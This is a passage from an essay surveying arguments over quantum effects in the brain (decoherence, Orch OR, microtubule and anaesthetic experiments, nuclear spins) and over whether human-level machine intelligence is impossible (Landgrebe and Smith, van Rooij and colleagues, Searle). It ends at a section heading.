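Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly superpositions in the brain would decohere. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions enter it through a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. A superposition of firing and not firing therefore puts a million ions in a superposition of inside and outside. A single ion would decohere in about 10^-14 seconds, when it next collided with something. A collision by any one ion destroys the whole superposition, so a million ions decohere about a million times faster.

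For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling electrical disturbance that some theorists think carries signals along the tube. He assumed the kink was in two well-separated places at once and included only the electric force from the nearest ion outside the tube.

| Superposition | What destroys it | Lifetime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with ions or with water | 10^-20 |
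| A neuron firing and not firing | Electric force of nearby ions | 10^-19 |
| A kink in two places on a microtubule | Electric force of the nearest ion | 10^-13 |

The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Tegmark estimated that even the longest-lived quantum states he considered would last only a ten-billionth as long as the fastest of these processes, and he concluded that the brain works classically.

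In 2002 Hameroff and two colleagues replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. In Orch OR, the two superposed states are separated by about the width of an atomic nucleus, not by tens of nanometres. In Tegmark's formula, the superposition's lifetime is inversely proportional to that distance, so this change alone makes it about ten million times longer, increasing it to roughly 10^-6 seconds. With other corrections, including one for how the surrounding material weakens electric forces, they calculated a lifetime of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They added that ordered water around microtubules might make it another thousand times longer.

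They were right that Tegmark had not analysed Orch OR's own superposition. But if a tubulin's two states differ only by the width of a nucleus, it is hard to see how they could affect whether the neuron fires. An electrical difference large enough to affect the neuron should also affect nearby ions, and the superposition should then decohere quickly. Orch OR also needs at least a billion tubulins in superposition together, and a larger group should decohere faster, by the same reasoning that applies to sodium ions.

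Tegmark also argued that an undiscovered quantum process with a very long lifetime would not help, because it would decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons, which decohere constantly. This is a good argument against whole patterns of firing being in superposition, but it does not exclude a small quantum device that works in isolation and then passes its result to the neurons. Engineers use quantum computers in a similar way.

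In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Pinguelli Rosa and Faber found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence and disputed some of the 2002 corrections, but they did not think calculations for a few cases could rule out every kind of quantum brain. A paper with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), defends a theory of mind in which decoherence plays an essential part. That theory relies on different quantum effects from those used in quantum computing, so it does not support the idea that the brain is a quantum computer.

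Supporters of quantum theories also object that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, which no living thing is in. Wiest (2025) points out in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that a steady supply of energy can keep some systems of vibrating molecules in step, rather as it keeps a laser going. Wiest also cites a later analysis of such systems, according to which the brain is too cold, not too hot, for useful quantum states, though the analysis modelled straight chains of molecules, not tubes.

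The most recent argument for long lifetimes is that water in the gaps inside tubulin might shield a quantum state. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, cites an experiment in which water in channels about 1.5 nanometres high weakened electric forces some 13 times as much as ordinary water does. Some of the gaps in tubulin are about that size. But the channels were made of boron nitride and graphite, and nobody knows whether water next to a protein behaves the same way. Echternach wants experimenters to measure decoherence times in microtubules directly, which would be far more informative than further corrections to a formula.

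### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Orch OR predicts that anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum states in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the effect of an anaesthetic. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They put each rat in a chamber with the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long the rat took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After several such sessions, they injected the rats with epothilone B, a cancer drug that binds to microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued the sessions for up to 22 days. The people doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug.

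After receiving the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to become unconscious (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer than before. This is a large effect by the usual standards (1.9 standard deviations), and a difference this big would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0016).

The weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, and rats can develop a tolerance to isoflurane. Four other rats, which never received the drug, also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days. Khan and colleagues calculated that tolerance might account for 40 seconds of the difference in the main experiment, which they considered a deliberately high estimate. But when they left out eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval for the difference fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, so tolerance could explain most or all of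 what remained. A second group of rats on the same schedule, injected only with the inactive solution, would have shown whether tolerance explained the difference.

Later studies also suggest a link between microtubules and anaesthesia. Ma and Wang report that another team found broadly similar effects in mice with different microtubule drugs, and that surgical patients who had received taxanes, a family of cancer drugs that stabilise microtubules, differed in their sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics. They still call for larger studies in independent laboratories, with plans published in advance. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which breast-cancer patients who had taken taxanes needed more opioid painkillers during surgery and had a stronger blood-pressure response to the first cut. However, their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ from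 those of other patients. Taxanes often damage nerves outside the brain, which could by itself change how the body responds to surgery.

Even if anaesthetics work partly through microtubules, they could do so without quantum effects. Neurons use these structures as tracks to transport materials to their synapses, so disturbing microtubules could weaken the signals between neurons. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with classical theories, but argue that isoflurane's known effects on synapses seem to involve other proteins. That makes the transport explanation less likely, but it is not evidence of a quantum state.

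Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, has another argument that anaesthetics act on tubulin. The strength of an anaesthetic gas closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil, and half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another usually makes a full dose. This suggests that the gases all act on one kind of target, and computer models of how they bind to tubulin reproduce the pattern. But a gas that dissolves well in oil should also bind well to oily pockets in many other proteins, so the pattern is not evidence for tubulin in particular. Wiest accepts that at least one other target contributes, because mice with non-functioning receptors for GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons, are somewhat resistant to isoflurane.

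All these experiments are about losing consciousness. Even if they showed that a quantum state keeps people awake, they wouldn't show that the brain uses it to reason. The state could be like a computer's power supply, which is necessary for calculations but doesn't perform them.

### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

Other experiments look for quantum effects in microtubules outside the brain. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and gives some of it back as a faint glow. Before it glows, a tryptophan can pass its energy to a neighbour. *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* measured how far the energy travels by adding a dye that absorbs it and checking how much the glow faded. The typical distance was 6.6 nanometres, about the size of one tubulin. With the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane, it fell to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres.

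In the classical picture, the energy hops from one tryptophan to the next, while in the quantum picture several tryptophans share it in a superposition. Ma and Wang think simple hopping has difficulty explaining how the energy travels so far, but Gassab and colleagues note that hopping through a suitably structured network might produce some of the same results. The anaesthetics' effect also has an ordinary explanation. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026), the experimenters attributed it to dielectric screening, in which the anaesthetic molecules weaken the electric forces between tryptophans. Whichever picture is right, the energy travels 6.6 nanometres, which is less than a thousandth of the width of a typical neuron's cell body.

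A related effect is *superradiance*, in which a group of molecules shares its energy and emits light faster than the molecules would separately. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) calculated that networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans in microtubules should be strongly superradiant. They also measured the light emitted by real samples. Echternach reports that free tryptophan re-emitted 12.4 per cent of the light it absorbed, separate tubulins 6.8 per cent, and assembled microtubules 17.6 per cent.

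Superradiance would produce the rise seen when tubulins join together. But assembly also changes the tryptophans' surroundings, and the low figure for separate tubulins shows how much surroundings can dim a tryptophan's glow. The microtubules might therefore be brighter simply because less of the energy turns into heat. Acting together doesn't always require quantum theory either, since a row of radio aerials driven in step radiates more strongly than the same aerials out of step.

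A bigger question is what any of this would do in a brain, where it is dark. Exciting a tryptophan takes about 170 times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, so thermal motion almost never excites one. Reactions involving oxygen make cells emit very faint light, and Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, suggest that such reactions might occasionally supply the energy. They simulated the eight tryptophans in one tubulin and followed the superposition while energy escaped as light. The superposition was largely gone within 5 nanoseconds in the state that radiates fastest and lasted tens of nanoseconds in the slowest. The vibrations of warm protein could shorten these times. Gassab and colleagues say they do not assume that neurons compute with ultraviolet light.

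Tens of nanoseconds is close to the 10^-8 to 10^-7 seconds that the later version of Orch OR needs, and supporters of the theory often cite such lifetimes in its favour. But these are lifetimes for a bit of energy shared among eight tryptophans, which has little in common with the superposition in Orch OR. That would involve shifted atomic nuclei in 10^15 or more tubulins, as many as millions of neurons contain.

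In the newest finding, described by Gassab and colleagues, swapping in a magnetic isotope changed how tubulins joined up to form microtubules. Isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry, but only some have magnetic nuclei. The effect might involve the same kind of electron pairs as the theory about birds. Isotopes also differ in mass, which slightly changes how fast they react, so experimenters need to compare the magnetic isotope with both lighter and heavier non-magnetic ones. If the effect is real and magnetic, it would show that spins can influence how a microtubule grows, but not that microtubules perform quantum computation.

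Gassab and colleagues conclude that microtubules are "an interesting but unresolved photophysical candidate" and not an established case of quantum biology. They classify the stronger claims about microtubules and thought as speculative. Three of them wrote the tryptophan simulation, so they are not hostile to the subject.

### Nuclear spins and brain scans

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that the brain holds quantum states in a different place, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. Each nucleus has a spin, which makes it act like a tiny magnet. These spins interact only weakly with their surroundings, so they can keep a quantum state much longer than ions or electrons can. In Fisher's theory, an enzyme splits a molecule that contains two phosphates and leaves their nuclei *entangled*, meaning that their spins are linked in a way that no ordinary shared history can explain. The phosphates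 then join calcium to form *Posner clusters*, which protect the spins and may end up in different neurons. If the spins affect how the clusters bind and break up, they also affect the release of calcium, which helps control signals between neurons. Entangled clusters could therefore coordinate the activity of distant cells.

Fisher's theory deals with decoherence better than the theories about microtubules, but Gassab and colleagues list problems with almost every later step. Detailed models suggest that the splitting reaction is a poor source of entanglement, that noise in watery surroundings shortens the spins' lifetime, and that the clusters tend to be less symmetrical than the theory requires. It is also unclear whether suitable clusters form and persist in living tissue, and nobody has shown that the spins affect any signal in the brain.

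Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in mice which hints that nuclear spins can matter in the brain. Xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics than isotopes without it. Ordinary chemical binding would be difficult to reconcile with this difference, but a magnetic effect on a single reaction would be enough to explain it, without any entanglement between neurons.

Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez claim to have detected entanglement in living people. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which measures signals from the nuclear spins of hydrogen, mostly in water. With unusual settings meant to remove ordinary signals, they found a signal that followed the heartbeat. It resembled a known electrical response of the brain to the heartbeat, and it varied with whether people were awake and how well they did on short-term memory tests. They reason that the signal comes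 from entangled spins in the brain's water and that only something quantum could have entangled them, so some brain process must itself be quantum.

The conclusion depends on the first step, because a signal with an ordinary origin could easily be connected with wakefulness or memory too. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the brain and slightly moves the tissue, and MRI is sensitive to both. Clear entanglement among these spins would be surprising, because at body temperature they point in almost random directions. A hospital scanner's magnet produces an excess of only about one spin in 100,000 in the direction of its field.

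Wiest notes that a published critic of the entanglement interpretation offered no other explanation of the signal. The complaint is fair, but an unexplained signal does not prove entanglement. A convincing test would measure something that only entangled spins can produce, and a second laboratory would need to replicate the result.

### What would a quantum state do for thinking?

A quantum state could exist in the brain without making anyone more intelligent. Wiest suggests several ways it might help, the clearest of which concerns memory. A Hopfield network, a simple classical model of memory, can reliably store only 15 or 20 patterns with 100 neurons, whereas some theoretical quantum networks can store exponentially more. Wiest presents people's large memory capacity as only circumstantial evidence that the brain uses quantum storage. Classical storage might also explain it, because later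 classical versions of the Hopfield network can store exponentially many patterns too, and a real brain has tens of billions of neurons.

Another argument starts from the mistakes people make. After reading a description of an outspoken woman called Linda, many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People also answer a pair of questions differently depending on which comes first. The mathematics of quantum theory describes such patterns well, because in quantum theory one measurement can change the result of the next. This doesn't mean that anything in the brain is in a superposition. A first question can change a person's state of mind in ordinary ways, and a laptop can calculate what the quantum formulas predict. Roeloffs and Tuszynski, who believe that the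 brain uses quantum states, accept that the mathematics can work without them.

If the brain were a general-purpose quantum computer, one might also expect people to be good at the tasks quantum computers do well, the best known of which is factoring large numbers. People are very bad at it. This isn't decisive, because evolution had no reason to favour factoring, but no mental ability is known to be so fast that only a quantum computer could explain it.

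### The cost of copying a quantum brain

Tegmark describes the view of Penrose and others that only a quantum computer could successfully simulate a brain. This would be because the amount of data needed to describe a quantum state grows exponentially with the number of parts. Describing just 50 two-state parts takes 2^50 numbers, which fill about 18 million gigabytes at the usual precision. If thinking depended on widespread entanglement among even a few hundred molecules, no ordinary computer could simulate it exactly by storing all these numbers.

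Simulating the effects that experimenters have reported so far takes much less computation. When many tryptophans share a single packet of energy, describing the state takes one number for each tryptophan, so 100,000 of them need 100,000 numbers, not 2^100,000. That is why Babcock and colleagues could model such large networks. Decoherence, which makes a quantum brain implausible, would also make a brain easier to simulate, because once two alternatives can no longer interfere, a program can pick one at random and discard the other.

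If someone found large, long-lived entangled states in neurons, the simulation would still be computable, and a quantum computer could avoid the exponential growth in computing resources. Researchers have already used early quantum computers to simulate the spins of electron pairs like those in the theory about birds. Gassab and colleagues expect the most practical approach to combine both kinds of machine, with ordinary computers running most of the simulation and quantum computers handling the few molecules whose electrons are most strongly linked. For now, approximations on ordinary computers often do better than quantum computers, which are still small and prone to errors. A brain that depended on entanglement could therefore delay brain simulation until much better quantum computers exist.

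But a machine can match a person's performance without simulating a brain, and it may not need the same quantum shortcut. A quantum search can find one item among a million in about 800 steps, while checking the items one by one takes 500,000 steps on average. A brain that carried out 1,000 quantum steps a second would take about 0.8 seconds, but an ordinary chip can check all million items in a few thousandths of a second. The quantum method would be faster for a large enough problem, and if its advantage were exponential, the problem would not have to be very large. To establish a practical ceiling, someone would have to find a mental task for which people have such an advantage and no good ordinary method exists.

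Roeloffs and Tuszynski use chess to illustrate the limits of classical search. They put the number of possible paths to checkmate at 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, far too many for any computer to examine. Yet IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was an entirely classical computer. It examined only a tiny fraction of those paths.

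## Must we be able to model a mind before a machine can match it?

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that human-level machines are impossible because mathematics cannot describe anything as complex as a living person. They accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system, and that a computer could simulate it given the right equations and starting data, but they think nobody will ever have these. This remains the core argument in the second edition of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). A separate argument, from the theory of computation, is that even if some program behaves as people do, finding one by learning from examples would take impossibly long.

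### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith defended their position again in October 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
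4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence generates.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Explicit equations can capture the behaviour of a *logic system*, such as a clock. A *complex system* is more like the weather or the stock market. Simon's (2023) review of the first edition lists the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith give for complex systems. Such a system's parts come and go, and its boundaries shift. Different parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy stops the system from settling down. Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing, and it is chaotic. It is also *non-ergodic*, which is the most important feature according to the 2026 paper.

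Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, allow that partial models are useful, and compare what a computer can do for the mind to what a weather forecast does for the weather. But they think a machine with general intelligence would need a model that is "adequate and synoptic". Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains that such a model's predictions must be accurate enough to rely on in the situation where someone needs them. Faster computers would not help, because we would still lack the model. Smith told the University at Buffalo (2022), in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule*, that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics "of greater significance than the invention of the calculus".

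Landgrebe and Smith's argument, unlike Penrose's, does not require the brain to follow non-computable laws. They call their view "nomological monism" and describe it as a version of strict materialism. They deny that anyone can come to know a complex system's dynamics, but they do not claim that those dynamics are "uncomputable once known".

### A bet that makes the average player rich and most players poor

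A process is *ergodic* if its average over one long history equals its average over many possible histories. A molecule in a bottle of still water eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so its average position over a long time matches the average position of all the molecules at one moment. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* takes its main example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly bets everything on a coin toss. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

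Suppose everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds. The expected wealth is about £13,150, but the median player has 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent of players finish with more than they started with, and a few of them are so rich that they raise the average. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to any one player.

Machine learning also relies on averages. A program *f* learns from *n* examples, each consisting of an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. Training adjusts the program to reduce its average error,

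(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. With enough examples, the average error on a fresh set of them is a good guide to future errors, provided that the future inputs and answers come from the same *distribution*, meaning that the same kinds turn up equally often. If the distribution changes, a small error so far guarantees nothing. A program that had learned people's travel habits from data up to 2019 would have been badly wrong in April 2020.

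Landgrebe and Smith hold that this always happens with human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so past behaviour is never an adequate sample of future behaviour. In a passage from their book quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), they write that new behaviour can emerge at every stage, so the data come from "a constantly changing, evasive distribution". Conversation is a central example for them, because each remark changes the context for the next and the speakers' intentions shift as they talk. They also dismiss AI systems' rising test scores, partly because the test questions may have leaked into the training data.

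### Two replies to the case for machine intelligence

A common argument that neural networks can be intelligent uses the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. The theorem shows that a network with one layer of units between its input and output can match any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, as long as the layer is large enough. Roughly, each unit adds a small bend to the output, and enough bends can trace any curve. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network should be able to reproduce it.

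Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it. They add that it covers only a fixed range of inputs, whereas new ones keep arising in life, and that it assumes there is a stable function to match. They are right that the theorem doesn't show that a machine can learn to be intelligent. But a function doesn't have to change whenever the world does. "Take an umbrella if it looks like rain" is a fixed rule that leads to different behaviour on different days. A language model's input includes the conversation so far, so a fixed network can likewise respond to a changing context.

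They also answer the argument that a computer could simulate a brain, which rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis. They point out that the thesis is unproven and that nobody could measure the brain's starting state. They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and could not predict an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated could not predict the environment either. If a simulated chemist were as good at chemistry as the original, the simulation would have human-level ability in chemistry, however badly both of them forecast the future.

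### From "no guarantee" to "impossible"

The coin-toss bet is non-ergodic but easy to model. The figures above for 100 rounds took a few lines of arithmetic. A program given the results of a few dozen rounds could work out both multipliers and warn players not to stake everything they have. A learner needs only the rule that governs a player's wealth, and that rule stays the same even though the wealth never settles down.

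Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. If so, the difficulty is a shortage of lasting patterns rather than non-ergodicity itself. How many lasting patterns human life has is an empirical question, but it clearly has some. Arithmetic doesn't change, grammar changes slowly, and people have resented insults throughout recorded history. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that language models have captured syntax fairly well.

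When conditions change, the theory of learning no longer guarantees success, but it doesn't predict failure either. Someone who learned to drive in Britain has no mathematical guarantee of coping with French roads, but most British drivers do. How well a program copes depends on what has changed and what it learned. The formula above also describes a program that learns once and then stops, but engineers can retrain a program on new data or let it look things up.

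The part of the argument about changing distributions applies to any learner, whatever it is made of. People learn from the past too, so if past experience were useless in a changing world, it would be useless to them as well. One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten made a broader objection, that the whole argument "proves too much" because whatever is mathematically impossible for a computer should also be impossible for a person. That objection needs more support, because someone could hold that brains work in a way that computers can't copy.

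Landgrebe and Smith answer that people can respond adequately to such a world "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. (Their 2021 paper *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, which made an earlier version of the argument, rejected AI researchers' common definitions of intelligence as too weak.) People do handle situations they have never met before, but decades of experience and a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years prepare adults to do so.

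Simon asks what it means to say that people "cope" with complex systems. Nobody copes with a hurricane by predicting it perfectly, and imperfect computer models are arguably the best tools anyone has for dealing with one. If coping requires an adequate and synoptic model, people don't cope either, and if rough approximations are enough, computers can use them too. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people cope without models, but then a machine might not need one either.

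Part of the trouble is that "model" can mean two things. Every program is a mathematical model in the sense that it follows definite rules, but that doesn't mean it has to accurately describe a brain or the world the brain deals with. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through weather that nobody could have forecast, and it contains no description of the weather. Intelligence takes far more than a thermostat has, and some of that may involve predicting things. How accurate the predictions must be depends on the task, and for human-level performance they only have to be about as good as a person's.

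### Building something without a theory of it

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the book's premise that the "only way" to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. If that were true, the difficulty of modelling brains would be a serious obstacle. *Your Book Review* mentions the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but in 2023 they still could not model the worm's behaviour.

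But evolution produced human intelligence without a model of the mind. Farmers bred dogs to herd sheep long before anyone knew what a neuron was, by keeping the puppies that herded well and breeding from those. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that evolution and farmers worked with living things, which are already complex systems, whereas engineers have to work with logic systems. These examples therefore don't prove that a computer can be intelligent, but they do show that trial and selection can produce abilities that nobody involved could have described in equations.

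Engineers already train neural networks by such a process. They choose a network's general design and a way to measure its errors, and an automatic procedure then reduces the errors by adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time. No one works out the numbers beforehand, and even afterwards the engineers can explain only part of what the network does. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer made the same point, writing that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time!"

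Landgrebe and Smith call trained networks "huge implicit models" and expect them to fail too, because they learn from samples of a distribution that keeps changing. But then it no longer matters much that we can't write down equations for the brain. Their case against today's AI depends almost entirely on what can be learned from data, where the theory shows only that success isn't guaranteed.

The second edition of the book adds an argument about practical intelligence, which Landgrebe and Smith say operates below consciousness and is the basis of the more intellectual kind. They say that no training data for it could ever exist. People indeed cannot write down everything they know how to do; a good negotiator, for example, may be unable to say how she knew the other side was bluffing. But a machine could also learn such skills as people usually do, from the results of its own attempts,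 without anyone having to put the skills into words.

Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof. In the passages he quotes, they write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and that the central nervous system cannot be modeled with "any existing form of mathematics". Those statements may well be true, but they don't rule out models that use mathematics not yet invented. Rapaport also doubts that AI needs the precision Landgrebe and Smith ask for. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has. It would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do.

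Simon distinguishes between copying one thing and making another of the same kind. No model can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but programs can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. If brains are as complex as Landgrebe and Smith say, it may be impossible to copy a particular person's mind accurately. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to survive death as a computer program, but an AI developer who wants a machine that can do a lawyer's work doesn't need to copy a specific lawyer.

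Landgrebe and Smith might instead make the weaker claim that a machine must itself be a complex system to be intelligent. Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. The patterns in Conway's Game of Life follow a few fixed rules, yet they arguably have all seven features of a complex system if we judge them from within the game. A neural network in training has several of these features. Its parameters keep changing, its training can be chaotic or nearly so, and it can get stuck in one region of possible settings, which makes the process non-ergodic. Even if no digital system qualified, engineers could still use cultured brain cells.

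### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from examples?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, granting that thinking is a form of computation and so that some program behaves as people do. They then offer a proof that no method can find such a program from examples in a realistic amount of time.

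The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Each situation is a string of up to *n* binary digits. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier than a real engineer's in several ways:

- Her data contain no errors and no bias.
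- She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that would meet her goal definitely exists.
- She only has to succeed with some small probability, and her program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would.

If 10 of the 1,000 possible actions in a situation are ones people might take, a random choice is right 1 per cent of the time, and her program has to do a little better than that. The margin can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

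A method is *tractable* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^30. To show that Dr Ingenia's task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues compare it with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

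The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a tractable learning method.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they are not.
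5. This would be a tractable way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. So Dr Ingenia has no tractable method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which look human but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building the parts of a mind separately would not help, because a tractable way to make and combine the parts would also be a tractable way to make the whole.

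Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it must also work on strings and labels that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method could be excellent at learning what people do and still be useless at Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof rules out only a method that learns every pattern that some short, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns are unlearnable, and building an AI doesn't require a method that learns them all.

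The same proof would apply to recognising photographs. If we replace "situations" with pictures and "behaviours" with the names of what they show, every step works as before. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to classify the photographs in a large collection called ImageNet. The proof would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Photographs are learnable because they have structure. Neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, and edges join up into shapes. Human behaviour has structure too. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules. But van Rooij and colleagues require only that a reasonably fast process could have generated the data, which allows data deliberately scrambled with a code.

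The problem is easier to see because they set a low standard for Dr Ingenia. About one word in 20 of written English is "the". Suppose the situation is an unfinished piece of English, the behaviour is the writer's next word, and there are 50,000 words to choose from. Random choice is right once in 50,000 attempts, and a program that always answers "the" is right about 2,500 times as often. Even if the program chooses at random in every other kind of situation, it does better than chance overall, provided that writing English makes up a fixed share of what people do. This simple program meets a standard that van Rooij and colleagues say no AI system can meet in practice, so the theorem can't be about actual human behaviour.

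The structure of the learner also matters, because every learning method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. No bias is best for all possible data, but one can suit a particular kind of data very well. The network that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias that makes human behaviour as a whole learnable. But children learn to behave like people in less than 20 years, from limited experience, so at least one suitable bias exists. Evolution took an extremely long time to produce it, and van Rooij and colleagues could reasonably say that engineers might need a very long time as well, though their theorem doesn't establish how long.

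A different proof might rest on the claim that people can follow any set of instructions, including a secret code, and that human behaviour must therefore contain some patterns no machine can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down along the way, the pattern may be much easier to learn. If the data leave it out, the task becomes unnatural, like guessing a coded message without the key. Computer programs probably already exist for many of the complicated procedures that people follow, and a machine could learn from those programs directly.

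Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, and does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Proving that it is unlearnable would first require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can ever provide.

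## Does intelligence depend on living tissue?

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could simulate a brain if anyone had the right equations and data. Other critics think even such a simulation would leave something out, because minds depend on what brains are made of. A brain's living cells burn sugar, repair themselves and start to die within minutes if the blood supply stops, and nothing like this happens in a chip. Most of these critics are concerned with consciousness, and some of them expect machines to keep getting more intelligent. But some of the arguments are also about performance, including the claim that organisms can do things no computer can.

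### Functionalism and the simulated storm

These critics reject *functionalism*, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of the job it does, not because of what it is made of. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state results from injury and leads to distress and efforts to make it stop. An octopus or a robot could be in pain if something inside it did that job. *Computational functionalism* adds that the job is a computation, so a computer running the right program would have a mind, whatever its chips were made of. Philosophers call the idea that a mind doesn't require a particular material *substrate independence*.

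The American philosopher John Searle attacked this view in 1980 with a story. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. A computer following the same rules would be in the same position, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought brains produce minds through their biological *causal powers*, much as stomachs digest food. In his view, simulating those powers doesn't reproduce them, just as simulating a storm doesn't get anyone wet.

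In his Chinese room story, Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If he was right, a machine could pass every written exam without understanding a word. His argument is therefore about understanding and consciousness, and it puts no limit on how well a machine can perform.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a simulation of something amounts to the real thing only if computation is all that the thing requires. Rain requires water and digestion requires food, but chess requires only moves, so a program that simulates a chess player does play chess. Seth accepts that at least some intelligence is like chess, because intelligence is about what a system can do, not what it feels.

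### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

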